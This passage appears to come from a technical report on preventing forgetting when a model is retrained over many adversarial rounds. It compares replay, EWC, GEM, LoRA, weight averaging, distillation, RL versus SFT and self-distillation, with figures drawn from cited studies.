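1. Train a first policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each situation, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train the next policy on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
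5. After N repetitions, choose the policy that does best on validation data.

In DAgger, as in adversarial rounds, each policy influences the data its successor trains on. But it records every situation the policy encounters, including those the policy handles well, so ordinary cases stay in the data.

The guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner has to commit to each policy before seeing the data that will test it. Let ℓ_i(π) be the loss of policy π in the situations that the i-th policy got into. A learner has no regret if

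(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) + γ_N

and γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. The left side is the average loss of the N policies, each in the situations it created. The minimum on the right is what the best single policy could have achieved on all those situations, if somebody had picked it with hindsight. A no-regret learner therefore does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy.

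At least one policy must be as good as the average, but it may not be the last one. If 19 policies have a loss of 3% and the twentieth has a loss of 43%, the average is still 5%. The algorithm therefore ends by comparing the policies on validation data. Ross and colleagues add that the guarantee also holds for a policy picked at random from the sequence. It doesn't hold for a team that always deploys its newest model, even if the team keeps every example.

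When batches contain only failures, each model gets its entire batch wrong, so the average error on the left side of the guarantee stays at 100%. A no-regret learner could have this record in the long run only if no single model would do well on all the batches. If such a model exists, annotators would eventually be unable to find enough of the learner's errors to fill a batch. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because Ross and colleagues rely on a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a deep network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its weights.

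According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the guarantee holds for any no-regret method that learns from each new dataset in turn, without pooling all the data. Gradient descent is one such method under the right conditions. In theory, then, the learner's stability matters more than keeping every example.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear models for 20 repetitions. In the racing game, each repetition added one lap of about 1,000 data points, and the kart stopped falling off the track after 15. Training on more of the expert's laps brought no improvement, because they were nearly all alike. In a version of Super Mario Bros., early policies often got stuck against an obstacle and filled the dataset with that one situation. Letting the expert take over some of the time slightly increased the average distance, from 2,980 to 3,030, possibly because it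 made the data more varied. Annotators who repeat a successful trick unbalance the data in a similar way.

### How little old data is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay language models need during a single stage of fine-tuning. They trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text while mixing in between 0% and 5% of the original data. Across 1,500 runs, the loss on the original data after fine-tuning closely followed

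L_pt = L⁰_pt + A D^β / ((1 + Bρ)N)^α + E

Here L⁰_pt is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other constants depend on the type of text. More new data causes more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bρ. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times as large.

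Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough as a rule of thumb, but their fitted constants suggest that the benefit varies a good deal. The next table shows the share of the formula's middle term that replay removes, calculated from those constants.

| New text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Computer code | 43% | 82% | 93% |
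| Wikipedia | 13% | 51% | 76% |

Wikipedia resembles the original web text and so caused less forgetting to begin with, which makes its low figures less worrying. The constant E, about 0.05, remains at any replay fraction. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining and would have undone some progress even on the original data.

Replay can also help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so more replay meant less pretraining. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code to do as well as they did with the best replay fraction. In 8-billion-parameter models,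 replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

The benefit of replay depended on how unfamiliar the new data was. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the code into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Examples of a newly discovered weakness are presumably rare in earlier data, which is some reason to expect replay to help in adversarial rounds, but Kotha and Liang did not test this.

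Cho and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a network learned 100 classes of small photographs in ten successive tasks. They varied the number of old images kept, and compared training the last model further with starting training over on the same stored and new images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Share of old images kept | Continue with replay | Restart |
|---|---|---|
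| 4% | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 20% | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| 40% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 60% | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 80% | 75.7 | 78.9 |

Four per cent was clearly too little here, although Bethune and colleagues found 1% sufficient in many cases. Their 1% is a share of training steps, using fresh text from an enormous collection, while Cho and colleagues' 4% is the size of the store, only 20 images per class, which the network saw repeatedly. That network also had to tell every new class apart from all the old ones, whereas a language model can learn mathematics without much change to how it predicts other text.

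With only 4% of the images stored, some specialised methods did far better than simple replay, and the best reached 66.2%. With 80% stored, that method led simple replay by less than two points and took four to five times as long to train. Simple replay may therefore be the sensible default for a team that can store much of its data.

The network also learned new classes less well as the store grew. By the tenth task, a store with 80% of the old images was more than seven times as large as the new batch. Resetting the weights before each task restored the ability to learn, which fits Dohare and colleagues' results on plasticity. Cho and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less computation. It moves the less active weights part of the way back to their previous values, then averages the weights over the rest of training. This reached 77.7% with 80% of the old images stored, slightly below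 a full restart.

### When to replay

Most methods mix old examples into every batch or replay them at regular intervals. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead times replay by how far the weights have moved. It adds up the length of every weight update since the start of the new task, and defines one "day" as the distance covered in the first 24 steps. It replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 of these days, a schedule taken from research on human memory.

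The store keeps 2% of each task's training data, or about 20 examples per task. At each replay, the model trains on all the stored examples twice. The loss includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their values at the end of the previous task, and the penalty is stronger if the weights have recently been changing quickly.

Forgetting is fastest at the start of a new task, which is the reason to replay more often then. In one sequence of tasks, the loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps of a new task, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Feng and colleagues then used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to compare replay schedules on 15 language tasks, keeping the total amount of replay the same.

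| Gaps between replays | Average final score | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Equal | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Decreasing | 37.2 | −7.8 |

When the same increasing gaps were measured in ordinary training steps instead of distance, the score was 41.3 and the BWT was −3.9. Replay timing clearly affected the score, but the amount of stored data affected it more. Storing 50% of each task instead of 2% raised the score from 42.5 to 46.4, more than twice the gain from switching from equal to increasing gaps. Forgetting remained substantial over longer sequences, with a BWT of −10.8 after 30 tasks.

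The distance that weights move is only an indirect sign of forgetting, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The length of a task's "day" did not correlate significantly with how much of that task the model eventually forgot. In adversarial rounds, the team can use a more direct sign, the score on each round's test set, and replay more examples from a round whenever its score starts to fall. Small rounds also have few steps over which to schedule replay. With 350 new examples and 32 per step, one pass takes 11 steps, fewer than FOREVER needs to measure its first day, so mixing old examples into every batch is simpler.

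### Replay without the old data

A language model can write its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before training on new data and let the copy generate text without a prompt. They use the loss

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

which has the same minimum as the loss at the start of this section if λ = ρ/(1−ρ). Their strong setting, λ = 10, is equivalent to ρ = 0.91. That is far more weight than 1% replay, although their replay batches are normally only a quarter of the size of the batches of new text.

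They compare two options for L_replay. The first is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the replayed text. The second is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and those of the model in training, which penalises any change in how the model would continue that text. On text that the frozen copy wrote, both push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL version gives a less noisy signal because it uses the probability of every possible token, while the ordinary loss counts only the token the copy picked as correct.

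In a small test, a 2-million-parameter model learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse them, sort their digits and add them modulo 1000, one task after another. It lost the earlier tasks completely without replay but kept them all when it replayed examples it had generated itself. The method also worked on a 205-million-parameter model that had trained on 30 billion tokens of web text before moving on to mathematics. This model forgot least with the KL penalty, and self-generated text worked as well as the original data. With LoRA, it learned less mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning and still forgot more of the original text.

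The most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose original training data is not public. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model produced passages that resembled pretraining data, such as the beginning of a medical abstract or a Python program. Marek and colleagues then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss, both with self-generated text and with public data from another model's pretraining. Training the model to predict the next token of that public data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn another unfamiliar set of texts.

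Marek and colleagues also separated forgetting caused by limited capacity from forgetting caused by the training process. To measure the limit on capacity, they trained 6-million-parameter models on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages, so a model this small could not hold both well, whatever the order of training. They then took two models of this size trained on English, one with 20 tokens per parameter and the other with 17,000, and trained them on Spanish with replay. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little capacity left, and every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. A stronger penalty protected its English but kept it from learning much Spanish.

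Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same loss in pretraining. One sign that a model lacks capacity is that stronger replay protects the old skill only by preventing the model from learning the new one. Adding parameters might help such a model, but more replay won't.

For models with capacity to spare, the learning rate made a large difference. Low rates caused less forgetting but needed many more steps to reach the same Spanish loss. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target loss quickly while forgetting little. The reduction in steps may therefore offset the compute that replay adds to each step.

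Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, and all except the arithmetic test added only one new task. Replay may work less well over twenty rounds, because a frozen copy can only reproduce skills it still has. If a skill is lost in round 5, it will be missing from the text the model generates in round 6.

Self-generated replay also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the frozen copy misreads sarcastic reviews and some of the replay data is sarcastic, the KL penalty pushes the new model to misread them too. A team trying to fix this would have to leave such reviews out of the replay data. Unprompted text may also lack the rare attacks that earlier rounds taught the model to resist, so the team should still store those if it can. On-Policy Replay, a related method, keeps old prompts and has the current model rewrite the answers. A sentiment classifier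 can't write reviews, but its developers could collect unlabelled ones and penalise the new model for answering them differently from the old model.

### Where replay fails

A team may not be allowed to keep old data. Users can ask a company to delete their messages, and a licence may allow training but not long-term storage. Replacing the old data with generated data only partly solves this, because a language model sometimes reproduces private text it memorised.

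Labels can also go out of date. Suppose a moderation team decides that insults against politicians no longer count as hate speech, but its store still contains hundreds of them labeled as hate speech. Replay then creates the same conflict as in the one-weight example, and the model learns a compromise between the two policies. Labels that were wrong from the start have the same effect for as long as they stay in the store. The team should recheck stored labels whenever its policy changes, which takes much less work for a store of 2,000 examples than for the full history.

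With a small store, the model can also memorise the stored examples without keeping the broader skill. Bethune and colleagues tested this with a 41-million-parameter model and 1% replay, limiting the replay data to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. When there was little new text, training ended quickly and a tiny store was enough. With a lot of new text, the model saw the same old tokens many times, and its loss on other pretraining text rose. In another run, training drew about 600,000 old tokens before reaching its best point, so the model would have seen a store of 32,000 tokens about 18 times. Testing on old examples outside the store reveals this problem, which the loss on the stored examples can hide.

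Replay protects only what the sample covers, as Kaushik and colleagues' experiments with older questions suggested. If nobody stored French reviews, the classifier could get worse at them while the replay loss stayed low. A random sample of ordinary inputs is more likely to include a neglected skill than the team's own list of skills is. But a skill that appears once in 10,000 inputs has only an 18% chance of being in a random store of 2,000.

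## Limiting how far each update moves the model

Besides replaying old data, developers can limit how much the model's weights or outputs change in each round. This may protect skills that the replayed data doesn't cover.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

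Here θ*_i is the value of weight i before the update and θ_i is its current value. F_i estimates how much performance on the old data depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the model's predictions. The team can delete the old data after using them once to calculate F.

In the two-weight example, suppose the model has learned task 1, whose input is (1, 0). Only the first weight affects the output, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free, so training on task 2 ends at the joint solution, (1, 1), without any forgetting.

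EWC works less well when the tasks come in the opposite order. Training on task 2 first gives the weights (1.12, 0.84), and F is then 0.64 and 0.36. Ordinary training on task 1 would then leave an error of 0.096 on task 2. EWC with λ = 1 reduces this to 0.059 but leaves an error of 0.047 on task 1, although the weights (1, 1) would fit both tasks. The model could have kept task 2 by lowering w₁ and raising w₂ together, but EWC penalises each weight separately and doesn't account for such combined changes. The full Fisher matrix does, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights.

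Protecting weights gets harder if several tasks come to depend on the same ones. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise text and to complete code. The two tasks relied on largely different weights when a separate copy was trained for each, but the overlap grew when one copy learned both in sequence. To reduce forgetting, they trace each prediction back through the network to find the important weights, then make smaller updates to them. They report less forgetting than with earlier methods.

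Gradient episodic memory (GEM), from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 paper, changes the training step instead of the loss. It stores some old examples and calculates their gradient, g_old, at every step. If ⟨g_new, g_old⟩ is negative, the step on new data would raise the old loss, so GEM replaces g_new with

g = g_new − (⟨g_new, g_old⟩ / ⟨g_old, g_old⟩) g_old

This removes the part of the step that conflicts with the old examples. With several old tasks, GEM uses the step closest to the original one that conflicts with none of those tasks.

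In the two-weight example, GEM allows the first step on task 2 because g_old is still zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves w₁ to 1.048. From then on GEM blocks any further increase in w₁, and training ends at about (1.048, 0.936). The error on task 1 is 0.048, a tenth of the error after ordinary training. However, GEM must compute an extra gradient for every old task at every step, which would be 19 extra gradients per step by the twentieth adversarial round. The team could avoid this by pooling its old examples, but pooling could hide a conflict with one particular round.

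### Adapters and weight averaging

LoRA trains small added matrices, which limit the rank of a weight change but not its size. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But in the two-weight example, the model forgets even though training on task 2 moves the weights in a single direction, a change of the lowest possible rank.

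The TRACE experiments and those of Marek and colleagues found that language models often forget more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, though in TRACE LoRA damaged general abilities less.

A team could instead keep a separate adapter for every round, so that no round overwrites another, but the system then has to choose an adapter for each input. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) adds that methods that add new parameters for each task are hard to use when the model must respond within a strict time limit.

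Weight averaging undoes part of an update after training:

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

In the two-weight example, the old model has an error of 0.6 on task 2 and the new one has an error of 0.48 on task 1. Averaging their weights with α = ½ halves both errors, which undoes half of the forgetting but also half of the new learning. The averaged model's mean squared error over the two tasks is 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the old model and 0.12 for the new one. Schumann and colleagues used weight averaging on language classifiers and reported fewer negative flips without losing the new model's accuracy gains. Averaging is less predictable in deep networks, where a point between two good sets of weights may perform badly.

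### Matching the old model's outputs

Different weights can produce the same outputs, so limiting changes in outputs leaves training more freedom than limiting changes in weights. Learning without forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, limits changes in outputs without using old data. It records the old model's outputs on the new inputs before training starts, then penalises the new model for departing from them. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities.

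Adversarial selection causes a problem for this method, because the old model is wrong about every example in a batch of its failures. Suppose it gives a sarcastic complaint only a 10% chance of being negative. If the loss gives the correct label a weight of 1 and the old model's output a weight of λ, training pushes the new model towards a probability of

(1 + 0.1λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 55%, barely enough to choose it. With λ above 1.25, that probability is below 50%, and the classifier stays wrong. The penalty makes more sense on ordinary or earlier inputs that the old model handles well.

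Methods for reducing negative flips apply distillation selectively. Positive-congruent training, from Yan and colleagues, gives distillation extra weight on examples that the old model got right. A batch of only failures contains no such examples, so this method also needs ordinary or earlier data.

MUSCLE (2024), a method from researchers at Apple, trains an extra adapter to keep a system compatible with its old version when developers replace the language model underneath a task-specific adapter. The paper reports up to 40% fewer negative flips in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. That was a single update to a new base model, which is a different problem from keeping fixes over many rounds.

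### A comparison on disguised insults

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on a toxicity detector that had to learn new disguises over time. They disguised online comments in nine ways, such as inserting symbols into words, replacing letters with similar-looking characters, or surrounding an insult with distracting text. They then trained a BERT classifier on the nine disguises one after another, with 2,584 examples of each. The table shows its final accuracy, in per cent, for four orders of the disguises.

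| Method | Average | Range over four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all data | 85.9 | 85.5–86.3 |
| GEM | 81.0 | 80.2–82.0 |
| EWC | 79.3 | 75.4–81.8 |
| Sequential training, no protection | 78.3 | 74.1–80.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 72.3 | 65.4–76.6 |
| DUCT, which merges weights from successive stages | 63.0 | 56.8–68.0 |

GEM closed about a third of the gap between sequential and joint training, and EWC closed about a seventh. GEM also stores old examples, and the comparison did not test simple replay of the same examples, so the benefit may come partly from having them. Learning without forgetting did worse than no protection, perhaps because the old detector's answers on an unfamiliar disguise were not worth imitating.

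ContiGuard, Kang and colleagues' own system, reached 86.5% accuracy. It uses a large language model to generate possible meanings for each disguised comment and gives them to the detector. Without these meanings, its accuracy was 82.0%, only a percentage point above GEM's.

This test resembles adversarial rounds more closely than most continual-learning tests do, because each disguise is a way to evade a detector. But Kang and colleagues chose the nine disguises in advance and did not select examples that the current detector got wrong. BERT is also far smaller than current chatbots, so the ranking may not hold for them.

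### RL's Razor

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. These answers are called on-policy data because they come from the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains the model on fixed answers written by people or another model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and RL. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction model on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. Stronger language models wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. The RL training for Qwen2.5 used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A correct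 answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for moving away from the old model.

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. A method can appear to forget little because it has learned little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best ones at equal performance on the new task. Models trained with RL improved on the new tasks with almost no change in their old scores, while those trained with SFT reached similar performance only by losing old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. They present these results as fitted curves and give no single figure for the gap.

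Larger models showed the same trade-off. In SFT on the chemistry questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities than the 3-billion model, but also lost a good deal of them as they reached high accuracy. Harmon and colleagues had found that larger models forget less in ordinary post-training. The chemistry questions are narrower training data, which may explain the difference.

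### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. They settled on the KL divergence from the old model π₀ to the new model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Their main test trained a small network to recognise clothes and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. The network answered with a digit, and for an image of an even digit, any even answer counted as correct. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much worse the network became at recognising clothes. RL rewarded any correct digit, while SFT trained the network to give particular ones, such as 0 for all even images.

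Equally accurate models can differ greatly in their KL divergence from the old model. Suppose the task is to label an image of an even digit with any even digit, and the old model gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. One new model could raise every even digit to 19.8% and lower every odd digit to 0.2%. Another could give 98.2% to the digit 0 and 0.2% to each of the others. Both would be right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.43 for the first and 3.1 for the second.

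The next table shows how well different measurements predicted forgetting in this experiment. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explains.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
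| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

EWC penalises essentially the Fisher-weighted change in the weights. Half of this change approximates the KL divergence on old data when the weights move very little, but the approximation gets worse as they move further. This may be one reason EWC offers only modest protection, though a measure that predicts forgetting poorly can still be a useful penalty.

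Two further results support the link between KL and forgetting, and show that the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated the correct labels closest to the old model's outputs and used them for SFT, the model forgot even less than it did with RL. When they used SFT to train a model to imitate one already trained with RL, it forgot about as little as the RL-trained model.

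The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates. They do not know why a large change on the new task disrupts other skills. But a team can measure this KL during a round without any old data, so it could serve as an early warning of forgetting in skills the team has no test for.

### Why RL stays close to the old model

Suppose the old model gives a correct answer with probability p(S), where S is the set of correct answers. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers leaves each correct answer y with probability p(y)/p(S). For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

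KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(·|S)) − log p(S)

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals the filtered distribution p(·|S). Filtering therefore gives the always-correct distribution nearest to the old model, at a distance of −log p(S). Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that RL with rewards of 0 and 1 is equivalent to repeatedly filtering in this way and fitting the model to the result. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the nearest always-correct model. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, and the proof uses KL(π ‖ π₀), the reverse of the best predictor in the table. The proof therefore explains the tendency but does not guarantee it.

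Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data) and lowers the probability of wrong ones. To test which difference might explain RL's lower forgetting, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used fixed answers and lowered the probability of wrong ones caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit therefore came from on-policy data.

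### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions (IFEval), answer knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve the number puzzle Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. The table shows the larger models' gain on the trained task and average drop on the rest, in percentage points. The training answers for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

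| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more on instruction following, so part of its larger drop there may reflect the extra learning. On Countdown, a number puzzle, GRPO learned far more than SFT and still lost nothing. In a separate test of conversation, SFT on Countdown reduced the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero, while RL left it at 42.0%. The fall to zero probably reflects a change of answer format as well as lost skill.

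Chen, Razin and colleagues' version of GRPO penalized KL divergence from the old model, so they repeated the training without the penalty. The balance between gain and drop hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. It usually produced smaller gains than GRPO, but its drops were still much smaller than those from SFT.

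They also found an alternative to full RL that uses less compute. When the model generated answers at the start of each pass over the data and SFT then trained it on the correct ones, forgetting was mild or absent. Generating all the answers once, before training began, was not enough.

Their explanation treats old and new knowledge as two humps in a probability distribution. SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the ideal model and π is the model being trained, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, KL(π ‖ π*). In a simulation where the model already had two humps, RL could move one to the new task and leave the other in place, while SFT drew probability away from the old hump. When the model had only one hump, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, as overlap with the old hump fell by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT. RL also began to forget in the two-hump case when the new task was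 far from anything the model already did.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both teams find that on-policy data protects old skills and that RL doesn't need an explicit KL penalty to preserve them. The second finding is consistent with *RL's Razor*, because KL can stay small without a penalty. The teams disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, across two models, three tasks and three training methods.

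Pooling the tasks makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Most of the KL values were below 65 for instruction following and knowledge questions but above 700 for SFT on Countdown, although the drops were of similar size. The same figures give correlations of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90 when each task is taken separately. Each correlation rests on six points and mostly reflects the gap between RL and SFT. Within SFT, a higher KL sometimes comes with a smaller drop. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a KL of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points with answers from the larger model, but a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points with its own. KL seems useful for telling safe updates from risky ones on the same task, but it is a poor way to compare updates across tasks.

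SFT on the old model's own correct answers is also a puzzle for the theory. These answers follow the old model's distribution filtered for correctness, which is the closest always-correct distribution to the old model. Yet this kind of SFT caused severe forgetting, and its KL was nearly ten times that of GRPO in the MMLU example. A likely reason is that the model fitted the particular answers in a small fixed sample, at most five per question, instead of the distribution they came from. Drawing new samples in each pass would correct for this. A team that wants to stay close to the old model should therefore measure the KL after training, since a dataset that looks safe can still cause a large change.

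### Self-distillation

RL needs a way to score answers, but many teams have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) uses such examples to create on-policy training data. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher gets the question and an expert's answer, and assigns a probability to every token the student could have written next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

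This works if the teacher can use the expert's answer without moving far from its usual behaviour. On tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of the requests alone and all of them when it saw the expert's answer. A perfect score is unsurprising when the prompt contains the solution, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in each. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

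In the test most similar to retraining over many rounds, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in sequence. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with SDFT, but with SFT its performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved on. In another test, models learned about natural disasters that had happened after their original training. Models trained with SDFT answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that required combining the facts, the scores were 98% and 80%.

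SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It worked poorly when the new behaviour was very different from the old, such as when a model was being taught to write out its reasoning for the first time.

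### On-Policy Replay

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy data for the old tasks instead of the new one. After each task, the current model answers stored prompts from earlier tasks. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones go into the next task's training data in place of the original answers. Training is still ordinary SFT. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TRACE.

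| Method | Replay share | Reported average accuracy | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential SFT | none | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| Ordinary replay | 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| On-Policy Replay | 1% | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| Ordinary replay | 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
| On-Policy Replay | 10% | 65.92 | −0.65 |

Most of the improvement over sequential SFT comes from replay of any kind. On-policy answers reduced the remaining forgetting by about half, but with 10% replay they did not improve final accuracy.

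The advantage in accuracy at 1% is also doubtful. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report an average of 62.57 for ordinary replay, but the eight task scores they list average 65.5. Those for On-Policy Replay average 66.1, so the gap shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.6. Ordinary replay's scores for Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3 also differ by exactly 0.40 points on six of the eight tasks, which would be a strange coincidence. The published scores aren't enough to recalculate the BWT figures, so those need independent replication.

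SDFT had a BWT of −1.00 on the same benchmark, better than On-Policy Replay with 1%. But it scored only 27.8 on summarising council meetings, compared with 59.7 for ordinary replay. Its good BWT may be partly due to weaker learning, which leaves less to forget.

It is also not settled why On-Policy Replay works. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best, BWT fell from −0.65 to −3.47, below that of ordinary replay. They credit the on-policy data in their abstract, but call the filter decisive when discussing this experiment. Replaying unfiltered answers would have helped to separate the two effects, since replaying the worst answers mainly teaches the model its own mistakes.

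### Applying these methods to adversarial rounds

Adversarial selection makes it harder to stay close to the old model, because examples that the model nearly always fails require a large change under any method. By the formula above, the nearest always-correct distribution is −log p(S) away, which is 0.7 if the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 if it succeeds once in a hundred tries.

They also give RL little to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. At a 1% success rate, this happens in 53% of groups of 64 answers (the size used in *RL's Razor*) and 95% of groups of five (the size used in *Retaining by Doing*). Before choosing a method, a team could sample several answers to each new example, because a model that failed once may succeed on other tries. For the examples it always fails, the team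 needs outside answers. SDFT can use these without a reward, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method whose teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer.

The restaurant classifier would benefit less from RL than a chatbot would. A chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways, and RL tends to favor the phrasings closest to those the chatbot already uses. A review has only one correct label, so RL and SFT push the classifier towards the same output. Replay and distillation on ordinary reviews are more promising for the classifier.

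Staying close to the old model can also preserve its faults. One version of On-Policy Replay ranks answers by the model's own confidence, so it needs no correct answers. On one set of arithmetic problems it scored 59.6, while ordinary replay scored 65.0, because confident mistakes passed the filter and went back into training. Even with a reliable scorer, the filter favours prompts that the model still handles well. If the fix for sarcasm had weakened in round 5, the filter would remove most sarcastic reviews from the replay data just when the model needed them, whereas replay with the original labels would keep them.

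The choice of reference model also matters over many rounds. Even if each round stays close to the previous model, small changes can add up, as the ninety small corrections did in the two-weight example. But a penalty for moving away from the base model works against all the fixes from earlier rounds. The previous model is the more sensible reference, provided the team also tests on every earlier round.

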